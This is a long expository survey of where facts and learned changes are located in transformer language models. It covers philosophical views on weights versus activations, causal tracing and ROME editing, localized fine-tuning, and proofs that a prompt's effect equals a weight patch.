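Philosophers distinguish occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive but can become active. Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep, so this belief is dispositional. If he actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, that judgement is occurrent. He says that in a neural network, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones.

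This division fits how long weights and activations last, but the claim that weights "encode" a disposition is ambiguous. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water, and its molecular structure explains that disposition. Weights likewise explain why the model would answer "Paris", but it doesn't follow that any part of them has the content "Paris is the capital of France".

Ramsey and colleagues considered the proposal that a stored belief is a disposition to produce a certain activation pattern. They agreed that such dispositions last, but denied that they are separate causes, since in Network A the same weights underlie all of them. Chalmers points out another difficulty, which is that a finite set of weights can't have a separate part for each of infinitely many beliefs. If you believe that Paris is the capital of France, you arguably also have the dispositional belief that Paris is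 the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese, and the same holds if you replace the claim about the moon with any other. At most, some dispositional beliefs have their own parts of the weights, and the rest depend on what the model can work out.

For this reason, Chalmers suggests that a "thought log", a running record of an AI system's attitudes, might include only occurrent attitudes or the most significant ones.

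In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) instead hypothesize that activations refer to things in the world and have truth conditions, meaning that they are true or false depending on how the world is. They describe the weights as encoding the model's learned knowledge, but do not claim that the weights have truth conditions. The weights could encode knowledge without having truth conditions if that knowledge is more like a skill than like knowing that something is true. A cyclist's nervous system, for example, stores the ability to balance but need not contain any true or false statement about balance.

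Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, offers a middle position based on the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. A system has explicit knowledge if it looks up a stored statement such as "Paris is the capital of France". It merely conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, whatever produces them. Tacit knowledge requires an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the outputs, even if nobody can read the rule off the system. Davies denied in 1990 that neural networks could meet his requirements. Budding argues that transformers can, and that preliminary evidence suggests some do.

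Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, rejects the search for a single vehicle and distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights from the contents of the activation vectors that pass through it. Mallory holds that a relation between two vehicles can represent a relation between two things only if the network has an operation that uses that relation. Attention heads perform such an operation when they take inner products between vectors at different positions. The same condition applies to weights, so even if two rows of an MLP matrix are very similar, their similarity represents nothing for the model unless some step of the computation depends on it.

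### Three test cases

A model might be able to answer correctly that kangaroos are marsupials, even if nobody ever mentions kangaroos to it. If only activations represent, the model never represents this fact, although Goldstein and Levinstein could still say that its weights encode the knowledge. For Chalmers, the model has a dispositional belief. But the ability to answer doesn't show that the model stored this particular fact. Network A correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though it saw neither sentence in training. Similarly, a language model that can answer that Paris is not the capital of Peru has probably not stored that sentence. An answer that the model would have to derive has no location of its own before the question is asked, even if the facts behind it do.

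A model may complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but name Lyon if the prompt begins with a note that the story takes place in a France whose capital is Lyon. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference between the answers must come from the prompts, through the activations. Finding out which city the model currently represents as the capital therefore requires examining the activations. The weights are needed to explain why the model answers "Paris" when the prompt does not supply the answer. In Chalmers's terms, the model could keep its dispositional belief about Paris while it occurrently supposes that the capital is Lyon. The boundary between the roles of weights and activations is less sharp than this example suggests, because a prompt's effect can sometimes be described as a temporary change of weights.

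Two networks can also behave identically with different weights. If every number in the matrix that produces an attention head's values is doubled, and every number in the matrix that converts the result back to the width of the stream is halved, the changes cancel and the model gives the same output for every text. Reordering the neurons of an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the output unchanged. A representation therefore can't simply be a list of weights, because these changes would destroy it without affecting the model's behavior.

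O'Brien and Opie found similar variety in practice. They trained 20 networks to almost 100% accuracy on a colour task and compared the hidden-layer weights of all 190 pairs. The correlations were scattered around zero. This may partly reflect the arbitrary order of the hidden units, since a "red" template could be the first unit in one network and the third in another. A better comparison would match the units before comparing their weights.

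Ramsey and colleagues took such variety as a reason to doubt that networks storing the same fact share anything that connectionist theory can describe. The colour networks suggest that they do, because in each one the activations for different colours fell into separate regions. Shea's clusters would therefore give a common description even where the individual weights did not match.

On some theories of belief, internal differences don't matter. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses interpretationism, on which a system has a belief if we can suitably interpret it as having it. If only behaviour counts towards that interpretation, two networks that behave identically have the same beliefs. On Budding's account, one of them could have tacit knowledge while the other merely conforms. Her distinction is more useful for editing models, because networks that behave identically now may respond very differently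 to the same change in their weights.

### Where is "Paris is the capital of France"?

Suppose a model has learned this fact and answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital. Applied to this model, the positions give different locations for the fact:

| Position | Before the question | During the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey and colleagues, if the model is like Network A | Spread across weights that also store other facts, with no separate belief | The same; the activation pattern is not the belief |
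| Shea | No current representation, though the weights determine the clusters | An activation pattern in the relevant cluster |
| O'Brien and Opie | Groups of weights, if their structure mirrors the fact | Those weights and the activations they produce |
| Chalmers | The weights, as a dispositional belief | The activations, as an occurrent judgement |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Knowledge encoded in the weights | Activations that can be true or false |
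| Budding | Any internal structure that corresponds to the fact and would cause the answer | The same structure, now in use |
| Mallory | Content stored in the weights | That content and the content of the activation vectors |
| Interpretationism | No particular part, because the belief belongs to the whole system | The same |

Part of this disagreement is about which states should be called representations, and experiments on models may never settle that part. Experiments can test whether the fact that Paris is the capital of France has weights of its own. If it does, removing those weights should stop the model from answering "Paris" however we word the question, and should also affect answers that depend on the fact, such as which city a traveller to the French capital should fly to. The model should still know that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

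## Where facts and training changes are located in the weights

Researchers looking for the weights that hold a fact have mostly searched the MLPs, which contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. An MLP resembles a memory that stores values under keys, which encouraged them to look there.

### MLPs as key–value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

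MLP(x) = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + …

Here x is the incoming stream vector, f is the nonlinear function, kᵢ holds neuron i's input weights, and vᵢ is the vector the neuron writes. They called kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value, though these are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. Suppose a neuron has the key (1, 1) and the value (0, 3), and f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If x is (2, 1), its inner product with the key is 3, so the neuron adds (0, 9) to the stream. If x is (−2, 1), the inner product is −1, so the neuron adds nothing.

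To see what the keys match, the researchers sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated it most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. A key in layer 1 matched text ending in "substitutes", and a key in layer 16 matched text about television shows. Patterns in the lower layers mostly depended on the last word, and patterns in the upper layers more often depended on the topic.

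The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues used the unembedding to find the token that each value promotes most, then checked whether this token came next in the text that best matched the key. It almost never did in the first ten layers. In the upper layers, the rate rose to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

These patterns are also not facts about the world, and the neurons act in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token ranked highest by the layer's combined output was not ranked highest by any single neuron. A fact could therefore depend on many neurons, as in Network A. Researchers still use the key–value view, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these neurons with features extracted by training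 a separate dictionary on a model's activations.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. The method runs a model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
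2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace the activation at one layer and position with its saved value. The model then computes the rest as usual.

The indirect effect of an activation is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run, the indirect effect is 0.4, so restoring that one activation recovers half of the lost probability.

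Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of the MLPs around a layer at this position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also found strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which was unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

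"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. When the MLPs at that position were held to their corrupted outputs, restoring the residual stream at the lowest layers no longer helped the model recover the fact, because the restored state was useful only if later MLPs could compute something from it.

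### Rewriting one fact

Tracing changes activations, so it cannot show directly what the weights store. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to rewrite individual facts by changing an MLP's second matrix, W. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the whole vector of neuron activations as the key and W times that vector as the value. Geva and colleagues had given each neuron its own key, whereas in ROME a layer has infinitely many possible keys, as Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) point out in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*.

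Suppose we want a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. We first record the neuron activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" after various random openings, and average them to get the key k\*. We then search for an output vector v\* that makes the model answer "Rome", with a penalty for changing how it continues "The Eiffel Tower is a". Finally, we replace W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

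The edit adds a rank-one matrix, which multiplies Λ by the input's dot product with C⁻¹k\* and is scaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions are common among the layer's other keys. Using it helps limit how much the edit changes the layer's outputs for those keys.

For example, let k\* be (2, 1), and suppose W returns (1, 0) for Paris when we want (0, 1) for Rome. The required change is (−1, 1). If we ignored C, the update would use k\* in place of C⁻¹k\*, and Λ would be (−0.2, 0.2). A different landmark with the key (2, 0) would receive (−0.8, 0.8), or 80% of the change. Now suppose the first neuron is active in much more text than the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.5, 1) and Λ is (−0.5, 0.5). The Eiffel Tower still receives the full change, but the other landmark receives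 half of it.

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong about ROME's limitations, reports that a model with this edit generated text placing the tower right across from St Peter's Basilica. The edit does more than make the model repeat the word "Rome", but it works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

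"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable than the inserted one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the new answers more probable than the old ones, but it reduced the score for similar subjects to 40.4%.

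Later researchers found that a single edit could ruin a model. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. The subject, "China", was a single token at the start of the prompt. For such subjects, the denominator in ROME's update formula can be much smaller than usual, which makes the update enormous. A corrected version of ROME avoids this failure.

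A successful edit may also work differently from the original memory. Benz and colleagues edited layer 17 of the same model to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany, then applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer. In the original model, a token related to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. In the edited model, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. This is a single example, but it suggests that the edit added a strong new signal without rewriting the old memory.

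### Tracing does not predict where edits work

ROME edits generalised best in roughly the layers where causal tracing effects were strongest on average, which seemed to confirm causal tracing. But averages cannot show whether tracing effects and editing success agree for any particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two for each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

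If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits at a layer should work better for facts with strong tracing effects there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

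The 94.7% is probably due in large part to the last layer, the only one of the nine tested where the average edit score was not above 96%. Scores were so high that little variation was left for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites later work that found the same weak relationship in more models, and proposes using gradients to choose layers instead.

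Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. The residual stream accumulates information, so an edit at one layer might override what several others have contributed. They think tracing may still be useful for showing where a model's activations carry a fact.

The layer that tracing identifies can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced the answer "Paris" in GPT-2 XL with three prompts about the Eiffel Tower:

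| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

Two prompts about the Space Needle traced the fact to different layers, 18 and 14. The model's weights were the same each time, so the fact cannot have moved. Benz and colleagues tried only a few examples on an old model, and the results tended to fall in the same broad region. These results are good evidence against treating a traced layer as a fact's exact location, but not against a role for the middle layers in general.

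Tracing also locates different forms of knowledge in different layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced a rule's formula and its description in words to layers 2–4 of GPT-J, and particular instances of the rule to layers 13–15. Attention may also matter more than the early results suggested. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,000 prompts in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and found strong effects from attention in roughly the first five layers, as well as the familiar effects from middle-layer MLPs. Changing both attention and MLPs produced better edits.

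### The same location with a different result

Masked diffusion models start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary language models of similar size.

In all four models, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, although the effects were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. This shared location is less surprising for Dream, which began training from the weights of an autoregressive model, than for LLaDA, which was trained from scratch. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by trying different layers.

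Edits in similar places worked less well in LLaDA than in Llama 3, the ordinary model paired with it, especially when answers were longer. With one-token answers, edits succeeded 92% of the time in LLaDA and 98% in Llama 3. With four-token answers, the rates were 27% and 89%. The method had optimised LLaDA's edits with the whole answer masked, but LLaDA also has to continue correctly after filling in part of the answer. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the optimisation, while editing the same layers, LLaDA's success rate on four-token answers rose to 73%.

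### Four meanings of "located"

People who say that a fact is located in a layer may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own test:

| Claim about the layer | Test |
|---|---|
| Its weights store the fact | Train models on different versions of the fact and see whether these weights differ accordingly |
| The model retrieves the fact there | Restore clean activations at the layer |
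| An edit there changes the fact | Change the weights and ask in several wordings |
| Damage there removes the fact | Delete the weights and ask again |

Suppose that in a simple model, layer 2 combines "Eiffel" and "Tower" into one vector, layer 6 writes "Paris" when it receives that vector, and a head in layer 20 copies "Paris" to the end of the prompt. Only layer 6 stores the link between the tower and the city, but tracing could find strong effects in the residual stream at any layer between 2 and 20, because restoring the stream at any of these points brings back the answer.

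Suppose a model is asked where the Eiffel Tower is, and layer 2 identifies the tower while layer 6 writes "Paris". An edit to layer 9 could subtract "Paris" and add "Rome", even though layer 9 previously had nothing to do with the tower. Deleting layer 2 would remove the answer, but also everything else the model can recall about the tower. If layer 7 also wrote "Paris", deleting layer 6 might change nothing.

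Causal tracing mainly gives evidence about where a model retrieves facts, and ROME gives evidence about where they can be edited. Park and Jo also disabled MLPs and found the greatest damage in the same region as their tracing, so the two methods can agree at this coarse scale. None of these experiments establishes where a fact is stored, because none shows that removing particular weights eliminates that fact alone. Some researchers now divide a model's weights into small components, and editing these by hand comes closer to showing this.

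### Different kinds of learning

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, compared five kinds of learning in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices that add to them. They placed these matrices in all 32 layers in some runs and in only eight early, middle or late layers in others.

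For each kind of learning, they wrote 25 small tasks, such as learning a new word for a familiar concept, and trained on eight or ten examples per task. They measured acquisition (accuracy on direct and reworded questions), transfer (accuracy in new situations) and boundedness (how often the model correctly held back when the new knowledge did not apply). The table gives acquisition and transfer for one favourable region and for all layers, in percent:

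| What the model learned | Region | Acquisition, region | Transfer, region | Acquisition, all layers | Transfer, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new word | Early | 97.2 | 40.6 | 99.7 | 84.9 |
| A new fact | Late | 52.1 | 63.1 | 89.6 | 82.0 |
| A rule of behaviour | Middle | 88.0 | 90.4 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| A cause and its effect | Middle | 98.5 | 68.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |
| A procedure | Middle | 75.6 | 62.4 | 82.7 | 68.7 |

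Training the late layers was better for acquiring rules of behaviour, with a score of 93.1%, but the model then often applied a rule when it should not have. Boundedness, or keeping what was learned within its proper limits, was 64.2% with late-layer training and 85.8% with middle-layer training. For new words, training only the early layers kept the meaning within its proper limits more often than training all layers, but the model was much worse at using the word in new situations.

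The result for facts differs from those for ROME and related methods, which usually work best in early-to-middle layers, so where an edit works depends on the kind of edit. One possible reason is that ROME calculates an update for a chosen key, while LoRA finds its changes by training on examples.

Training all layers involves more parameters, but the main patterns persisted when the comparisons matched the number of parameters. Ramnauth and Scassellati then repeated the experiment on four more models. In all five, facts transferred better when the late layers were trained than when the early layers were, and rules stayed better bounded with training in the middle layers than in the late ones. However, the kind of learning explained only 25.0% of the variation between the results, while the choice of model explained 34.2%. They warn against treating the regions as separate modules. Their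 experiments show where learning can succeed when researchers confine it to particular layers, but ordinary training may make its changes elsewhere.

### What later training changes

Language models are usually pretrained on large amounts of text, then post-trained on example answers, human preferences or tasks with checkable results. Researchers can find what post-training changes by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, left 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights unchanged. Training on example answers also changed few weights if the examples resembled what the model already produced, but preference training on unfamiliar data changed most of them.

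The number of changed weights doesn't show what the changes do. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, instead measured the direction of the changes in the residual stream. They compared 14 post-trained models with their base models, using two 50-dimensional reference subspaces. The input subspace contains the directions along which a layer's input activations vary most. The prediction subspace contains the directions to which the unembedding responds most strongly.

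The ratio reported for each weight change is the share of its squared size that lies in a subspace, divided by the share expected for a random change. In a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, a random change would have about 1.2% of its squared size in a 50-dimensional subspace, so a ratio of 2 means about 2.4%.

Changes to the query and key matrices, which read from the stream, had an average ratio of 2.08 in the input subspace. Changes to the matrices that write attention and MLP outputs had an average ratio of only 1.10 in the prediction subspace. OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed the same pattern when preference training was measured separately from the earlier training on example answers, with ratios of 2.67 and 1.29.

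Post-training changed every group of matrices that Ruscio and Thompson examined. The ratios measure the direction of these changes, not their size, so they don't show that preference training mainly alters the reading matrices. The pattern also appears with other kinds of training. When they continued training the small model Pythia-410M on ordinary text, example answers or preferences, all three versions had read ratios well above 1 and the same write ratio, 1.42. The last part of the model's original pretraining had also produced strongly aligned changes to the reading matrices.

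The way networks learn explains much of this. As in the colour networks of O'Brien and Opie, each training example changes a matrix by the outer product of an error signal and the matrix's input. A matrix that reads from the residual stream takes a rescaled stream vector as input, so its changes favour directions that are common in the stream, whatever the goal of training. When a matrix writes to the stream, the direction written depends on the error signal. In Pythia-410M, these signals pointed most strongly into the prediction subspace around step 1,000 of 143,000. The write ratio, now measured on the full weights, peaked at 2.52 at the same step and fell to 1.30 by the end of training.

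Later training can still work by changing any of these matrices. Ruscio and Thompson trained LoRA additions of equal size on example answers, restricting them to different groups of matrices. Changing only the query and key matrices gave about 83% of the improvement from changing all groups, while changing only the writing matrices gave about 98%.

Post-training may leave facts where they were but change how the model uses them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) traced facts to nearly identical places in Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, but *Moir* (2026) found that the strongest tracing effect in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14. Both results may be right, since the models and tracing procedures differed. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) followed circuits, the groups of components that perform particular tasks, and found that skills that rely on attention moved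 between components more readily than knowledge in MLPs. A circuit found before post-training therefore did not reliably describe the finished model.

Activations give further evidence that post-training changes how models use information. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained linear probes on models before post-training and tested them on the same models afterwards, and vice versa. The probes transferred well at the positions of the text the model was asked about. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, they transferred worse in deeper layers, but new probes trained on each version could still recover the information. Post-training had changed how the models encoded the information at that position without removing it.

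## When context acts like a change of weights

Post-training changes a model's behaviour by changing its weights, but a prompt can change the behaviour without altering any weight. For example, a model can often do an unfamiliar task after reading a few worked examples, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that, for any one token, the prompt affects the output exactly as a certain change of weights would.

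### The token patch

Consider an attention step followed by an MLP whose first matrix is W. At some token, let attention's output be a when the model runs without the context and a + δ when it runs with it. The matrix then produces Wa or W(a + δ). We want a matrix M that we can add to W to make up the difference:

(W + M)a = W(a + δ)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves Ma = Wδ. If M satisfies this, the rest of the MLP receives the same numbers as it would with the context, so it gives the same output.

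Many matrices satisfy the equation. Dherin and colleagues choose the one with the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The equation fixes the inner product of each row of M with a. The shortest vector with a given inner product with a lies along a, because any perpendicular part would add length without changing the inner product. Each row is therefore a multiple of a, and stacking the rows gives

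M = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, which must not be zero. This is the outer product of Wδ and a, divided by a number, so it has rank one. Dherin and colleagues call it the minimal token patch. A ROME edit that ignored the matrix C would have the same form.

Let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let a be (1, 0) and δ be (0, 1). With the context, W produces (1, 1). The formula gives a patch M with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so W + M has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) and turns (1, 0) into the same output, (1, 1). A patch with the rows (0, 5) and (1, 7) would also work for this token, but its Frobenius norm is about 8.7 instead of 1.

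Suppose attention's output at another token is (0, 1) without the context, and the context again adds (0, 1). The result should be (0, 2). But the patch turns (0, 1) into (0, 0), so the patched matrix still produces (0, 1), as if there were no context. The minimal patch has no effect on any vector perpendicular to a. The second token therefore needs its own patch, and in general the patch has to change from token to token.

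### From one block to a whole model

The derivation above leaves out the residual stream, which carries attention's output past the MLP as well as into it. Dherin and colleagues therefore also add δ to the bias, a fixed vector that some MLPs add to their output. They computed both changes for every layer of a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, in which the model infers a linear function from examples in its prompt. The layers' outputs with these changes differed from their outputs with the prompt by only about 10⁻⁶. Since the equality follows from algebra, the small difference mainly shows that rounding errors do not build up.

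Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, point out that this version does not exactly match the standard prenorm design. In their version, f is the MLP's full normalised input without the context, and g is the corresponding input with the context. The patch is W(g − f)fᵀ/‖f‖², and it works at any position in any layer. They checked this on small transformers, also with linear regression.

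Many large models have no bias to absorb δ, but *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) shows that other weights can. In Llama and Falcon models, the MLP's last matrix can absorb it. In Google's Gemma models, a vector that rescales the MLP's normalised output can, provided none of the numbers it multiplies is zero. The paper also extends the proof to mixture-of-experts models, and to whole networks by patching one layer after another.

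One test of the method used Gemma 3 1B and a prompt requesting a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. At each step, the method computed new weight patches to replace the prompt and everything written so far, and the patched model received only the latest token. With 32-bit numbers, it produced the same next token as the original model every time. With the less precise bfloat16 format, 87.5% of tokens matched, and a more stable calculation raised this to 100%. The method also worked on Falcon-7B and on a larger Gemma model with an image in its prompt.

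If normalisation fixes the size of the MLP's output and no trainable vector rescales it, the MLP cannot compensate for a large enough δ, so no patch exists. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built this way.

### Does the prompt train the model?

The patch changes as the prompt grows. Dherin and colleagues show that we can write these changes as steps of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. But they point out that we can write any series of additions to a matrix this way if we choose a suitable loss, so this alone is weak evidence that the model is performing gradient descent.

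Their comparison with fine-tuning is more informative. They gave a trained transformer example pairs from a linear function and computed the patch after each new pair. Separately, they fine-tuned the MLP on the same pairs. Both methods reduced the error on new inputs in similar ways, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. For a simplified model with hand-chosen weights, they also proved that reading the examples has exactly the same effect as one step of gradient descent. This is good evidence that in-context learning can resemble training on linear regression, but it does not show what a large model does with ordinary text.

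The theorem holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. It also holds if we replace attention with another layer that takes in context. So the existence of a patch is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

### One patch for many tokens

A patch that worked for every token would be more useful, but one doesn't always exist. Suppose W is the identity, attention's outputs at three tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the context adds (0, 1) to each. Only a patch with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) is right for the first two tokens, but it adds (0, 2) to the third, so no patch is right for all three. The least-squares patch has the rows (0, 0) and (⅔, ⅔). It adds 0.67 to the second number for the first two tokens and 1.33 for the third, when it should add 1 for each.

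Here a fixed vector would do better than any matrix, because the context adds the same amount to every token. This is what a steering vector does. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, use both. They average δ over example texts to get a vector, and find a matrix by least squares. They then add both to the model's weights, layer by layer. With Gemma 3 1B, they obtained these scores, in percent:

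| Task | With the prompt | With a fixed patch and no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate a French word (similarity of meaning) | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up a value in a new 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |

A patch for rewriting toxic sentences reduced their toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, about as much as the prompt did, but the rewritten sentences were less similar in meaning to the reference answers.

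Mazzawi and colleagues describe the results for translation and capitals as highly comparable to prompting, which is too generous for capitals. Accuracy there fell by about 31 percentage points, even though the model already knew many of the capitals and the patch had to convey only the task. For the dictionary patches with 32 entries, accuracy dropped from 91% to 42.7% when the test questions were worded differently from those used to compute the patch. The researchers attribute this drop to overfitting, which better tuning might reduce.

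Another approach is to train a second network to produce the weight changes. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a network that reads a document and outputs LoRA matrices in a single pass. The network is trained to produce matrices that make the model answer without the document in its context as it would with the document there. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) presents a later version that generates the matrices for all layers jointly. With these matrices installed, the model actually runs with different weights, and the same matrices are used for every question about the document.

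### What the theorem shows about location

Four apples at £3 each cost £12, as do two at £6 each, but buying four at £3 doesn't raise the price to £6. This is the theorem in one dimension, with W = 3, a = 2 and δ = 2, for which the formula gives M = 3. A model with a prompt computes W(a + δ), or 3 × 4, rather than (W + M)a, or 6 × 2. Dherin and colleagues therefore call the weight change "implicit". Goldwaser and colleagues warn that the equivalence doesn't show that a transformer runs a learning algorithm.

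The theorem therefore does not show that a model stores its prompt in its weights. Goldwaser and colleagues had to run the model with the prompt and record its activations before they could compute the patches. They also note that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output. They spread theirs over all the layers to keep each one small, but in theory a change to the last layer alone could reproduce the prompt's whole effect. Researchers thus partly choose where the patch goes, but the prompt's information is in the key-value cache, since clearing the cache removes the prompt's influence on later tokens without changing any weight.

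Weights and activations are arguably partly interchangeable descriptions. We usually treat W as part of the model and a + δ as its input, but we could equally treat δ as a temporary part of the model. The output for that token gives us no reason to prefer either description.

Work on steering supports this reply. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats a layer's computation as Wx plus a bias b. Fine-tuning can change both W and b, LoRA changes W, and adding a steering vector is the same as changing b. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare small changes to an MLP's weights with small changes to its input. The effects have nearly the same form, except for a term from the MLP's last matrix, which steering after the MLP can supply. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering should count as a way of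 adapting a model, alongside fine-tuning.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) shows that the cache in ordinary attention acts like a weight change that the model recomputes for every query. In linear attention, a variant without softmax, each earlier token contributes the outer product of its value and its key. For example, a token with the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1) contributes a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), the same matrix as the first patch above. The model can store the sum of these products as one matrix and multiply every later query by it, just as it multiplies by a weight matrix. The sum still counts as an activation only because it depends on the text.

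But the two descriptions are not always interchangeable, because equal outputs for one token don't guarantee equal outputs for others. Adila and colleagues show this with a layer that adds F(x) to x, where F(x) equals x for positive numbers and zero for negative ones. The layer turns 2 into 4 and leaves −2 as −2. Suppose we want it to turn −2 into 2 but still turn 2 into 4. Rescaling F cannot do this, because F(−2) is zero. Steering that multiplies the layer's output by −1 turns −2 into 2, but it also turns 2 into −4. Combining them works, since multiplying F by −3 and then reversing the sign of the total gives −x + 3F(x). In their experiments on real models, training weights and steering together improved on the better of the two methods alone by up to 3.8%.

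### Lasting and passing changes

The changes also differ in what they affect and how long they last:

| Change | What it affects | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal token patch | One token in one context | It never occurs unless someone installs it |
| Key-value cache | Later tokens in the same text | When the program discards the cache |
| Steering vector | Every token to which someone adds it | When they stop adding it |
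| Fine-tuning or an installed fixed patch | Every text | When someone reverses it |

A cache can last long enough to complicate Chalmers's view that weights encode dispositional attitudes. After a prompt that sets up Lyon as the capital of France, a model may be disposed to answer "Lyon" for the rest of the conversation, even while it discusses something else, and that disposition depends on the cache as well as the weights.

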